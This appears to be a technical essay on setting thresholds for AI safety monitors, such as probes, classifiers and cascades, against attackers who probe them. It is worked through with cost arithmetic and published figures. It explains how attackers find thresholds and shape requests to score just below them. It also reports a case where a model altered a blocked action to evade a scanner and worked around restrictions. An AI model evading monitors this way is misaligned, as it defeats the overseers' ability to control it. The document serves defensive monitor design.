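# Choosing Operating Points for AI Monitors When Adversaries Can Probe the Threshold

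## What a monitor's threshold does and how adversaries test it

An AI monitor is a system that gives each exchange with an AI model, or each action the model takes, a suspicion score, and triggers a response when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models use monitors to find the few requests for help with weapons or computer intrusion among many ordinary ones. More recently, they have also used them to catch models doing things nobody asked for. The threshold is usually chosen by weighing false alarms against misses, on the assumption that attackers won't change their behavior. But attackers who want something from the model try different approaches, see which get through, and adjust. A threshold that looked sensible on last month's data may then catch almost none of them.

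### What a monitor reads, and what follows a flag

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current training techniques too fragile to suffice, so a separate monitor is needed. The simplest monitors read the text of the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. Reading both helps because an answer can look innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the monitors that the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models. When Anthropic switched to a monitor that reads each answer together with its prompt, the rate at which human testers found serious vulnerabilities fell by about half.

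Another kind of monitor, the activation probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, the numbers the model computes anyway while it processes text. The name is unrelated to an adversary's probing, which is discussed below. Because these numbers already exist, the probe needs very little extra computation. Kramár, Engels and their co-authors at Google DeepMind put the saving at more than ten-thousandfold compared with a language model doing the same job. Monitors have more to read when the model is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks with software tools. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's tool use and written reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people.

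A monitor's flag can trigger responses other than a refusal. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model, and when a check fires, a less capable model usually answers instead. A flag can also just trigger closer inspection. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, and the user noticed nothing unless the larger one also flagged the exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a query to a manager. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a process with more stages for the company's internal traffic: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally human responders.

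The most severe response is action against the user's account. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), violations can lead to a warning, a suspension or a permanent ban, and the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Users filed 52,000 appeals in those months and won 1,700. These figures cover all violations, including use from countries the company does not serve, so they show the scale of enforcement but not any one monitor's error rate.

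### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A monitor reduces whatever it reads to one number and flags the item if that number exceeds a threshold. The simplest activation probe that Kramár and colleagues describe multiplies a model's internal states by a set of learned weights, averages the result over the text, and maps the average to a value between 0 and 1. The mapping preserves the order of the scores, so a threshold on the raw average, which can take any value, works equally well.

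The monitor can err by flagging a harmless item, called a false positive or false alarm, or by letting a harmful one pass, called a miss. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful items it flags, and the *miss rate* is the share it lets pass. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are harmful, which is presumably tiny on a public AI service.

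The examples from here on use an invented service that handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful (a base rate of 0.01%). Scores for harmless and harmful exchanges each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless exchanges and 4 for harmful ones. This is a good monitor, because the average harmful exchange scores higher than all but about 3 in 100,000 harmless ones. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then a threshold of t gives a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(t) and a detection rate of 1 − Φ(t − 4).

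| Threshold | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Detection rate | Misses a day | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 22,750 | 97.7% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1,350 | 84.1% | 16 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 32 | 50% | 50 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | fewer than 1 | 15.9% | 84 | 98% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 means the monitor flags about 21,400 fewer harmless exchanges a day but misses about 14 more harmful ones, or roughly 1,600 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. Raising it from 3 to 4 avoids fewer than 40 false alarms for each extra miss. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common harmful exchanges are. Those figures determine which threshold has the lowest expected loss.

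The last column of the table, unlike the two error rates, depends on the base rate. If one exchange in a hundred were harmful instead of one in ten thousand, a threshold of 3 would still flag 0.13% of harmless exchanges and 84% of harmful ones, but 86% of the flags would be correct instead of 6%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, called its *operating point*. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný write in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* that the curve's main advantage is that it does not change when base rates and costs do, since both change constantly in security work.

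Companies that monitor consumer traffic choose operating points with very few false alarms. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. On a million exchanges a day, that is 500 flags instead of 3,800. To hold its false positive rate at 0.05%, the invented service would need a threshold of about 3.29, and its monitor would catch 76 of the 100 harmful exchanges. (The 76 comes from the assumed bell curves and is not an estimate of Anthropic's detection rate.) How low a threshold can be depends on what a flag triggers. A first stage that only refers exchanges to a second check can use a much lower threshold. At 1.28, it would flag a tenth of the harmless traffic and miss about one harmful exchange every three days.

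Announcements about safeguards tend to conflate moving a threshold along a curve with improving the curve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A higher threshold could have achieved the same cut, but with more misses. Anthropic instead rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from and retrained it, which changes the curve, and checked that the new version still generally flagged dangerous content. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show what moving the threshold alone would have achieved.

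### Just below the line

This arithmetic takes the harmful scores as given. A detection rate of 84% means the monitor flagged 84% of a collection of known attacks. That rate predicts how well the monitor will detect future attacks only if they resemble the ones in the collection.

Lisý and colleagues describe an intruder who tries to get into a server by guessing passwords. The defender has a detector that counts login attempts per second, and must choose the rate that triggers a manual inspection. If the rate is too low, the defender spends the day investigating people who have forgotten their passwords. If it is too high, the intruder can guess fast enough to have a good chance of getting in. When the defender catches an attack, they block the intruder's network address.

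Put some numbers on it. Say inspection starts at ten attempts a second. An intruder who knows nothing of this and guesses a hundred times a second soon loses the address. One who knows the rule guesses nine times a second, triggers no inspection, and gets through 777,600 guesses in a day. Lower the rule to five and the informed intruder drops to four. The threshold still does some good here, since it has cut the attack from a hundred guesses a second to nine. But it works as a speed limit and catches nobody who knows where it is. (Lisý and colleagues go on to build a game from this case, in which the defender varies the limit at random.)

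Guesses per second are an example of *attack intensity*, or how much the attacker attempts at once. More intense attacks gain more but score higher. With an AI monitor, intensity might be how much dangerous detail a request seeks, or how openly it seeks it. An attacker can lower the score by toning a request down or disguising it, but the answers get worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for two disguises of a kind that had beaten an earlier monitor. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions when asked plainly, but 49% and 32.3% under the two disguises. The gap between the two disguised results worried the researchers because it suggests that somebody will find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

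In the invented service with its threshold at 3, the detection rate falls from 84% to zero if all 100 harmful exchanges come from people who know the threshold and can shape their requests to score 2.9. The 1,350 false alarms a day remain. If only half of the attackers can do this, the rate falls to 42%. The harmless traffic would look the same, and a test on the old collection of attacks would still give 84%.

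An attacker must first find the threshold. If the detector is public software, as Lisý and colleagues note, the attacker can run a private copy and test against it. An attacker can't do this with a monitor that reads the internal states of a model on a company's own servers. They must instead submit items and learn from the monitor's response where it flags, which is called *probing*. Probing has a *search cost*, which is the attempts, time, money and lost accounts that go into finding an attack that passes. Evading a monitor is also harder than the password attack in one respect. An intruder guessing passwords can set the guessing rate exactly, but someone rewording a request cannot see its score and learns at most which side of the threshold it fell on.

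### What the response gives away

How much an attacker learns from an attempt depends on what the monitor's operator does with the flag. A visible refusal or fallback immediately shows that the item scored above the threshold, and an ordinary answer shows that it scored below. A delayed penalty is much less informative. If review happens after the session, or the operator closes the account a week later, the attacker learns that something scored too high but not which of several hundred items it was. The attacker learns least when the operator doesn't announce the flag, but one who can judge the quality of an answer still learns something by noticing that it has dropped.

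In June 2026, Anthropic began making Fable 5's help less effective, without telling the user, when a request looked like work on building frontier language models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them and they must therefore be robust, while invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly and produce very few false positives. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations (WinBuzzer, 2026). Anthropic apologized, made the safeguard visible, and said that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers (Fortune, 2026). If the company's account is right, developers can't choose a monitor's threshold separately from its response, because a monitor that shows its flags needs a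 wider margin to be equally safe.

### Two kinds of adversary

The obvious adversary is an outside user with one or more accounts. Each attempt takes time and perhaps money, and the user may lose the account if flagged. How much the user can probe the monitor depends heavily on how easy it is to get a new account.

A less obvious adversary is the monitored model itself, in the sense that its behaviour can adapt to the monitor's responses in a way that gets past them, with no malice implied. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on a model built to work alone for very long stretches. In one incident, an automated scanner blocked the model's attempt to reach other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model altered the attempt so that the scanner no longer detected it, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose. In another, it spent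 an hour finding a way around restrictions that had made earlier models give up. OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system. The company paused access, and before restoring it added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session and alert the user.

Such a model has no account to lose. Halting a session loses the user some work and wastes some of the company's computing time, but it is unclear whether the model loses anything, so penalties that would deter a person with a credit card have no clear counterpart. Persistence also makes it easy for the model to keep trying. Unlike with a stranger, though, the company can retrain the model and replay old situations to see whether a new monitor would have caught the behaviour, as OpenAI did before restoring access. A single service may face both kinds of adversary. OpenAI's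 *Managing frontier AI risk* puts protection against misuse and misalignment under one heading for the company's public products.

### The decisions, in order

Whoever sets the threshold must first decide how much weight to give missed attacks and false alarms, and estimate the base rate of attacks, because the trade-off between the two errors depends on both. The next step is to find the best single fixed threshold against attackers who respond to it, which may differ from the best one against attackers who do not. How quickly attackers can respond depends on how many attempts their search takes, which must be estimated separately. If the search takes few attempts, the operator can draw the threshold at random from a chosen distribution and decide how much to tell users about it. The operator can also look for probing across many queries and decide what to do about the accounts behind it.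 Finally, the operator must decide how to test the threshold in use and what evidence would justify moving it.

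## Setting a threshold from costs and base rates

If attackers ignored the threshold, the operator could calculate the best one from the monitor's score curves, the base rate, and the relative cost of a false alarm and a miss. Attackers do respond to the threshold, but the calculation is still worth doing because models that account for their response use the same costs and score curves.

### The expected-cost rule

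Flagging a harmless exchange is a false alarm, and letting a harmful one pass is a miss. For an exchange with a given score, flagging has the lower expected cost when the cost of a miss times the probability that the exchange is harmful exceeds the cost of a false alarm times the probability that it is harmless.

Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into quantities the operator can estimate. The probability that the exchange is harmful is proportional to the base rate times how often harmful exchanges get this score, and the same goes for harmless ones. Rearranging gives the rule: flag when

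likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × share harmless) / (cost of a miss × share harmful)

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often harmful exchanges get a given score than harmless ones do. If it rises steadily with the score, the rule reduces to a single threshold, but with a real monitor it may not rise steadily. A score of 7 might be stronger evidence of harm than a score of 8, especially if the operator has estimated the ratio from a few hundred attacks. Most operators would rather smooth the estimates than treat a higher score more leniently.

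In the invented service, the likelihood ratio at score s is e^(4s − 8). Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. There are 9,999 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, so the right-hand side is 9,999/100, or about 100. Setting 4s − 8 equal to the natural logarithm of 100, which is 4.6, gives a threshold of about 3.15. The monitor then raises about 813 false alarms a day and catches 80 of the 100 attacks. Measured in false alarms, the total daily cost is 813 + (20 × 100), or about 2,800, compared with 10,000 without a monitor.

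Only 9% of the flags are correct because missing a harmful exchange counts as 100 times as bad as a false flag. At that ratio, flagging breaks even when an exchange has about a 1% chance of being harmful, which corresponds to a score of 3.15. The low share of correct flags therefore doesn't show that the monitor is bad.

When the operator lowers the threshold slightly, the detection rate and the false positive rate both rise. The increase in the detection rate divided by the increase in the false positive rate is the slope of the ROC curve, and it equals the likelihood ratio at that score. The best operating point is therefore where the slope equals the right-hand side of the rule, here 100. At that point, adding 0.01 percentage points to the false positive rate adds one percentage point to the detection rate. For this service, that means 100 more false alarms for each additional attack caught,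 which matches the assumption that missing an attack is as bad as 100 false alarms. Below a threshold of 3.15, each additional attack caught brings more than 100 false alarms.

The answer changes a good deal with the cost ratio:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.73 | 97 | 61 | 39% |
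| 100 | 3.15 | 813 | 80 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.58 | 5,000 | 92 | 1.8% |

A tenfold increase in either the cost ratio or the base rate lowers the threshold by 0.58, because the rule uses their product. The base rate therefore deserves as careful an estimate as the cost of a miss.

If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms but the operator assumes 100, the daily cost is about 60% higher than it would be with the correct ratio. If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms but the operator assumes 1,000, the daily cost roughly doubles. In both cases, using the monitor is still much better than having none.

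### Pricing the errors

Security engineers have long used this calculation. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) applied it to programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. Their traffic figures came from a 1998 test that simulated a day at an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. They assumed that missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. Their main detector had five settings, which caught between 60% and 72% of intrusions, with false positive rates from 0.002% to 0.015%.

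The most lenient setting had the lowest cost, with about 99 false alarms a day and 12 of the 43 intrusions missed. Its average cost per session was about 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm, compared with 0.033 times with no detector. A sixth, even more lenient setting might have been better still, but none was available. Ulvila and Gaffney also calculated that an administrator should ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion, and treat every session as an intrusion if more than about 7 in 1,000 are.

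They use this to criticize a popular way of ranking detectors, the area under the ROC curve. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one no better than chance, and it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would choose. For example, in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used activation probes to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in the data it was reading. One probe had an area of 0.92, but when its threshold was set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

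Ulvila and Gaffney count the responder's time and the slower service users get in the meantime as costs of responding to an alarm. The costs of missing an intrusion are the damage the intruder does while undetected and the cost of repair. They suggest starting from industry surveys to estimate these costs, but prefer an organization's own records.

Records of how many people rephrase a refused question, complain or cancel can help the operator of an AI service estimate the harm from false alarms. Records help much less with misses. Most people who get a forbidden answer probably do nothing with it, but a very few might do something terrible, so the average harm of a miss depends on events that have not happened. One sensible person could judge a miss to be as bad as 100 false alarms, and another could judge it to be as bad as 100,000.

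The rule so far also assumes that a caught attack costs nothing. Ulvila and Gaffney drop this assumption in an appendix, and the threshold then depends on the difference between the cost of missing an attack and the cost of catching it. This matters for AI monitors because a flag may prevent only part of the harm. If a flagged user gets an answer from a weaker model that is still half as useful to them, the flag saves only half the cost of a miss, so the threshold should be higher.

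A service that can respond in several ways should therefore set a separate threshold for each response on the same score. Suppose that banning a harmless user is 100 times as bad as refusing them once, which makes a wrongful ban as bad as a miss. Suppose also that banning a harmful user prevents later attacks that would do as much harm as one miss, in addition to the harm the refusal prevents. The best threshold for bans is then about 4.3. The operator would still refuse everything above 3.15, and would ban the user in 38 of the 100 harmful exchanges a day and in about eight harmless ones.

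### A budget instead of a price

An operator who cannot defend a figure for the cost of a miss can set a limit on false alarms and catch as much as possible within it. This is the Neyman–Pearson rule, named after the two statisticians who proved that the best way to do this is again to flag everything above some likelihood ratio. The two rules offer the same operating points and differ only in how the operator picks one.

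So every budget, even an unwritten one, implies how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The threshold of 3.29, which held the invented service's false positive rate to 0.05%, is the one an operator would choose if a miss were as bad as 57 false alarms. The budget can also be a limit on reviewers' time. If reviewers can read 200 flags a day, the threshold has to be about 3.64, and they will see 64 attacks and 136 false alarms. That threshold is right only if a miss is as bad as about 14 false alarms. An operator who believes the figure is nearer 100 has a good argument for hiring more reviewers.

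A false positive budget works best when the limit is real, such as a fixed number of reviewers or a refusal rate above which customers leave. The operator also doesn't need to estimate the base rate, because the false positive rate depends only on harmless traffic. But this means the threshold doesn't adjust when the base rate changes. If attacks became ten times as common, the expected-cost threshold would fall from 3.15 to 2.58, while a threshold set for a 0.05% false positive rate would not move. An operator with a usable estimate of the costs should prefer the expected-cost rule. An operator who uses a budget should calculate how costly it implies a missed attack is relative to a false alarm, and check whether that is plausible.

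### Two thresholds and more than one monitor

In a cascade, a cheap monitor passes exchanges that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a slower but better monitor. Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade from an activation probe and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and set both thresholds on validation data. It made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, sending more cases to Flash increased the error, so the probe improved accuracy as well as saving money. The error bars are wide, though.

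When the first monitor can only refer cases to the second, as in the two-stage system described earlier, the combined false positive rate is the product of the two monitors' rates if they err independently. But misses accumulate, because an attack gets through if it fools either monitor. Figures from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show both effects. The agent normally asks its user to approve each command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people tire of this and stop reading what they approve.

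In auto mode a two-stage classifier decides instead. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the first stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the full system only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the full system could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. If one action in a thousand oversteps, the expected-cost rule favors adding the second stage unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. The second stage therefore seems worth adding if a miss means a deleted file, but not if it means a leaked password.

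Operators with two monitors can also respond when either one raises an alarm. Ulvila and Gaffney combined their detector with a second one that was worse at every setting. On the simulated base, responding to either alarm cut the expected cost from 0.009 to about 0.005. Pairing two equally good detectors brought it below 0.003. When intrusions were much rarer, the best policy was to respond only when both detectors raised an alarm.

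These gains depend on the two detectors making independent errors, which is partly true for AI monitors. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on known attacks, an activation probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. In their final system, the probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the two scores are then averaged with nearly equal weights. An attacker who finds a disguise that fools both monitors would remove much of the benefit.

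When the second monitor and the human reviewers share one budget, the operator has to divide it between them. A workable method is to fix a rule for when the second monitor runs, subtract the cost of running it from the budget, and spend the rest on human review of the exchanges with the highest combined likelihood ratio. The operator then repeats this with other rules and keeps the one that catches the most.

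Suppose the invented service has a budget of 1,000 human reviews a day. With its one monitor, reviewers would see 81 attacks. Suppose it then adds a second, independent monitor that is much weaker, with a mean score for harmful exchanges only 2 standard deviations above the mean for harmless ones. If each run of the second monitor uses as much of the budget as a hundredth of a review, running it on the 20,000 most suspicious exchanges uses the equivalent of 200 reviews. Reviewers would then see about 90 attacks in the remaining 800 reviews, chosen using both monitors' scores.

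### How two laboratories chose

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a version of the expected-cost rule for the Gemini probes, which screen for requests to help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that the probe should almost never flag ordinary users, but that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. However, according to their list of datasets, the validation data held only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so the weight of 2 would have affected the final test score but not the choice of threshold.

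The weights of 50 and 5 apply to the rates of false alarms and misses, not to counts, so they don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. Their ratio of 10 is the slope on the ROC curve, which already includes the base rate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a slope of 10 means that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the last row of the table above. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a miss is about 100 times as bad. The paper gives no base rate, so readers cannot tell which ratio was intended. At its chosen threshold, the probe selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless short security questions, and missed 8.6% of short undisguised attacks. It did much worse against prompts rewritten to evade it.

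*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic set thresholds for the first version of its system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The researchers tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a collection while staying within several limits. The classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most five points on a set of harmless questions that sound harmful. They could also flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat prompts. The paper gives no cost for a missed attack. An earlier prototype, tuned for robustness, was hard to break but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product Anthropic could sell.

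For the newer classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues simplified the budget to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. Three systems calibrated this way later flagged 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of production traffic. The limit set on WildChat also held in production, but the systems flagged less traffic than it allowed and presumably missed some attacks they could have caught without exceeding it.

The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% flagged by Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design. Comparing it with the 0.38% reported for the first version would overstate the drop as seven-eighths, because that figure was the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations and came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Human testers found serious vulnerabilities in the final system about a quarter as often per attempt, which is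 better evidence of progress.

### Measuring rates this small

An operator who wants a false positive rate of 0.05% must also check that the monitor achieves it. If the monitor flags none of 6,000 harmless exchanges, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.05%, because a monitor with exactly that rate would flag none of them one time in twenty. By Gao's general formula, certifying a rate of at most α, with a chance δ of being wrong, requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) independent harmless items. At 95% confidence, that is 59 items for a 5% rate and 5,990 for a 0.05% rate. These minimums are enough only if the monitor flags none of the items. In one of Gao's experiments, only 23 suitable items were available, too few to certify even a 10% rate, and the procedure correctly returned no threshold.

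The 0.38% in Anthropic's first study is 19 conversations out of 5,000. Chance alone could easily have made the count 13 or 25. At the newer system's rate, the same sample would contain two or three flags.

A large service can get around this by reading its flags. At a threshold of 3.29, the invented service produces about 580 flags a day, and reviewers who read them all will know the false positive rate to within about 10% after one day. The miss rate is much harder to measure, because the 24 missed attacks are among more than 999,000 unflagged exchanges, and a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. So operators have to measure detection on known attacks instead.

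The operator must also decide whether to measure the false alarm rate per step or per task. Gao points out that a monitor that flags 5% of harmless steps will flag 40% of harmless tasks if each task has ten independent steps. Even at 0.1% per action, an agent that takes 200 actions per session would trigger a false alarm in 18% of its sessions, so a threshold that suits a chat service can be unusable for long agent tasks.

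Some statistical methods choose a threshold from a sample of labelled data and guarantee the resulting error rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of guarantee. The weaker kind holds on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. The stronger kind holds for all but a small share of those samples, say 5%, so it requires a more cautious threshold or more data. An operator needs at least 1,999 harmless items to guarantee a false positive rate of 0.05% on average, and Gao's 5,990 to guarantee it with 95% confidence. I expect most operators of a safety monitor to want the stronger kind, since they draw only one sample.

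*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested models that give a yes-or-no decision with a score meant to be a probability. If the scores were true probabilities, an operator could calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. For example, if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator would flag anything scoring above about 1%. But one model's scores were off by an average of 3 percentage points on one dataset and 29 on another. Simple ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the intended risk in about half the settings, while a method with a statistical guarantee exceeded it in 7.8%.

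The risk they controlled was the share of harmful items among those let through. This measure is informative on their datasets, where between 44% and 67% of items were positive. On a service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, an operator could meet a 1% limit on that share with the monitor switched off.

All these guarantees assume that future traffic comes from the same population as the calibration sample. That assumption failed in Gao's agent experiment even though nobody was attacking the monitor, and thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20%. A guaranteed false positive rate also doesn't imply a useful detection rate. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, false alarms stayed within the limit on two sets of harmful conversations, but detection was nearly complete only on the set the classifier had been specially trained for. It was below 80%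 on the other.

### What the calculation holds fixed

A guarantee about false alarms is less exposed to adversaries because it concerns harmless users, who mostly don't know where the threshold is and have no reason to study it. Their traffic drifts with new products and fashions, but not in response to the threshold. The detection rate is more exposed because adversaries can change their requests when the threshold moves. When the expected-cost rule compares 3.15 with 2.58, it treats harmful scores as fixed, as though the same 100 people would send the same 100 requests at either threshold.

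Attackers who know the threshold would change their attacks to suit it. If attacks stayed the same, lowering the threshold from 3.15 to 2.58 would catch 12 more of them a day and raise about 4,190 more false alarms. But if every attacker was already scoring just below 3.15 and now scores just below 2.58, the lower threshold catches no attacks.

The base rate estimate also becomes too low when attackers adapt, because operators usually calculate it from the attacks they catch. If half the attackers learn to stay under the threshold, the operator sees half as many attacks and may conclude that attacks have become rarer. Using the halved estimate in the rule raises the recommended threshold from 3.15 to 3.32, which lets attackers score higher without being flagged.

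Lowering the threshold against informed attackers can still be worthwhile, because they get worse answers when they tone down their requests to stay below it. The rule doesn't include the resulting reduction in harm, so it can't be used to decide whether that reduction justifies 4,190 false alarms a day.

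## Choosing one fixed threshold when attackers respond

To calculate that reduction in harm, the operator has to work out what attackers want and what they can change. The usual framework is the *commitment model*, or Stackelberg game, in which the defender sets a threshold first and the attacker, knowing it, responds in whatever way best serves the attacker's goals. For each possible threshold, the operator works out the attackers' best response, then adds together the harm they would still do and the harm from false alarms. The best fixed threshold is the one with the lowest total.

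### What to estimate about attackers

The calculation starts from r, the attacker's gain from an attack that gets through, and p, the attacker's loss when the monitor catches one. Both are measured in the attacker's own terms, and only their ratio affects the result. The loss is usually easier to estimate, since it is mostly the price of a new account and the time to set it up, plus a risk of prosecution for some attackers. The price people pay for the same help elsewhere is a rough guide to the gain.

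The operator also needs to know how quickly the gain rises with attack intensity. Testers can estimate this by toning down harmful requests until they pass and then grading the answers.

Attackers also differ in how closely they study the monitor. A spammer sends everyone the same message without studying any one filter, while someone after a particular target may study that target's filter for weeks. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe earlier work on setting e-mail filters against both kinds of attacker at once. The operator therefore needs to estimate what share of attackers will adapt. This is the hardest figure to get, because attackers who adapt successfully disappear from the record of caught attacks.

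### The detection rate that deters

Suppose first that attackers cannot change their scores and can only decide whether to attack. If the monitor's detection rate is d, an attack brings a gain of r with probability 1 − d and a loss of p with probability d. Its expected value is (1 − d)r − dp, which is zero or less when

d ≥ r / (r + p)

With r = 10 and p = 2, the monitor has to catch 10/12 of attacks, or 83%. The formula also holds for an attacker who keeps trying until one attack succeeds. At 83% detection, that attacker fails five times on average before succeeding, and five losses of 2 cancel the gain of 10.

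Economists often write the formula differently. In *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007), a hacker gains µ from every intrusion and incurs a penalty β if caught, so the detection rate needed to deter the hacker is µ/β. This β equals r + p, because the penalty must cancel the gain before it leaves the hacker worse off.

In the invented service, different gains and penalties lead to very different thresholds:

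| Gain r | Loss p | Detection rate that deters | Threshold | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 83% | 3.03 | 1,210 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 4.00 | 32 |
| 100 | 2 | 98% | 1.94 | 26,300 |
| 100 | 10 | 91% | 2.66 | 3,850 |

The threshold in the first row, 3.03, is only slightly lower than the 3.15 that the expected-cost rule recommended when a miss was as bad as 100 false alarms. At 3.15 the monitor catches 80% of attacks, so an attack is still worth 0.4 on average and all 100 attackers carry on. The total daily harm, including missed attacks, is equivalent to about 2,800 false alarms. At 3.03 attackers no longer gain on average from attacking, so they stop, and the only harm left is the 1,210 false alarms. Every flag would then be false, and someone who looked only at the flags might conclude that the monitor was useless.

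Deterring attackers with r = 100 isn't worthwhile. Even with the higher penalty, deterrence takes 3,850 false alarms a day, while letting them attack and catching four-fifths of them results in a loss equivalent to 2,800 false alarms a day.

If all attackers are alike, a small error in r or p can change the number of attacks from 0 to 100, so the operator should allow a margin. If r is really 12, the monitor has to catch 86% of attacks, which requires a threshold of 2.93. This lower threshold adds about 470 false alarms a day. Errors have less drastic effects when attackers differ. If 50 attackers have r = 10 and 50 have r = 100, a threshold of 3.03 deters the first group, and the monitor catches 42 of the second. The total cost is about 2,050, well below 2,800.

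Some attackers, perhaps including AI agents, lose nothing when caught, so only a 100% detection rate would deter them. A lenient response to flags causes a similar problem. If a flagged attacker loses 2 but gets a fallback answer worth 5 to them, they gain 3 even when caught, so even a 100% detection rate would not deter them.

### Attacks that stay just below the threshold

Many attackers can lower their scores by asking for less or asking less openly. Suppose 20 of the invented service's 100 attackers learn that the threshold is 3.15 and stay just below it. The monitor misses all 20, and it still misses about 20% of the other 80, or 16 attackers. Daily misses rise from 20 to about 36.

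Lowering the threshold from 3.15 to 2.58 catches none of the 20 attackers who have adapted, but it makes their attacks weaker. If an attack scoring 4 is as bad as 100 false alarms, and each point taken off the score removes a quarter of that harm, then an attack just below 3.15 is as bad as 79 false alarms and one just below 2.58 is as bad as 64. The harm from the 20 attackers therefore falls by the equivalent of about 285 false alarms a day. The lower threshold also catches ten more of the 80 attackers who haven't adapted, which prevents harm equal to another 960 false alarms. But it raises 4,190 more false alarms, so the change isn't worthwhile.

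The best threshold in this example is about 3.16, almost the same as when nobody adapted, because two effects nearly cancel. With only 80 attackers left to catch, a low threshold is less useful for catching attackers, but it now also limits how much harm the other 20 can do. The best threshold depends on how quickly attacks become less harmful as their scores fall. It would be 3.21 if a toned-down attack did as much harm as a plain one, and 3.03 if taking one point off the score removed all the harm.

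Cunningham and colleagues measured how much each disguise reduces accuracy, but to choose a threshold, an operator would also have to know how far each disguise lowers the monitor's score.

In practice, few attackers can control a request's score precisely enough to land just below the threshold. Suppose they choose an intended score, and the actual score varies around it with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the gain is 2.5 per point of intended score, so an attack with an intended score of 4 is still worth 10, and that p is still 2. Against a threshold of 3.15, the most profitable attack has an intended score of 2.25, and the monitor catches about 18% of such attacks. Against a threshold of 2.58, the most profitable intended score is 1.81, and the monitor catches 22%. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the strength of the attacks by about a fifth but raises the share caught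 by only about 4 percentage points.

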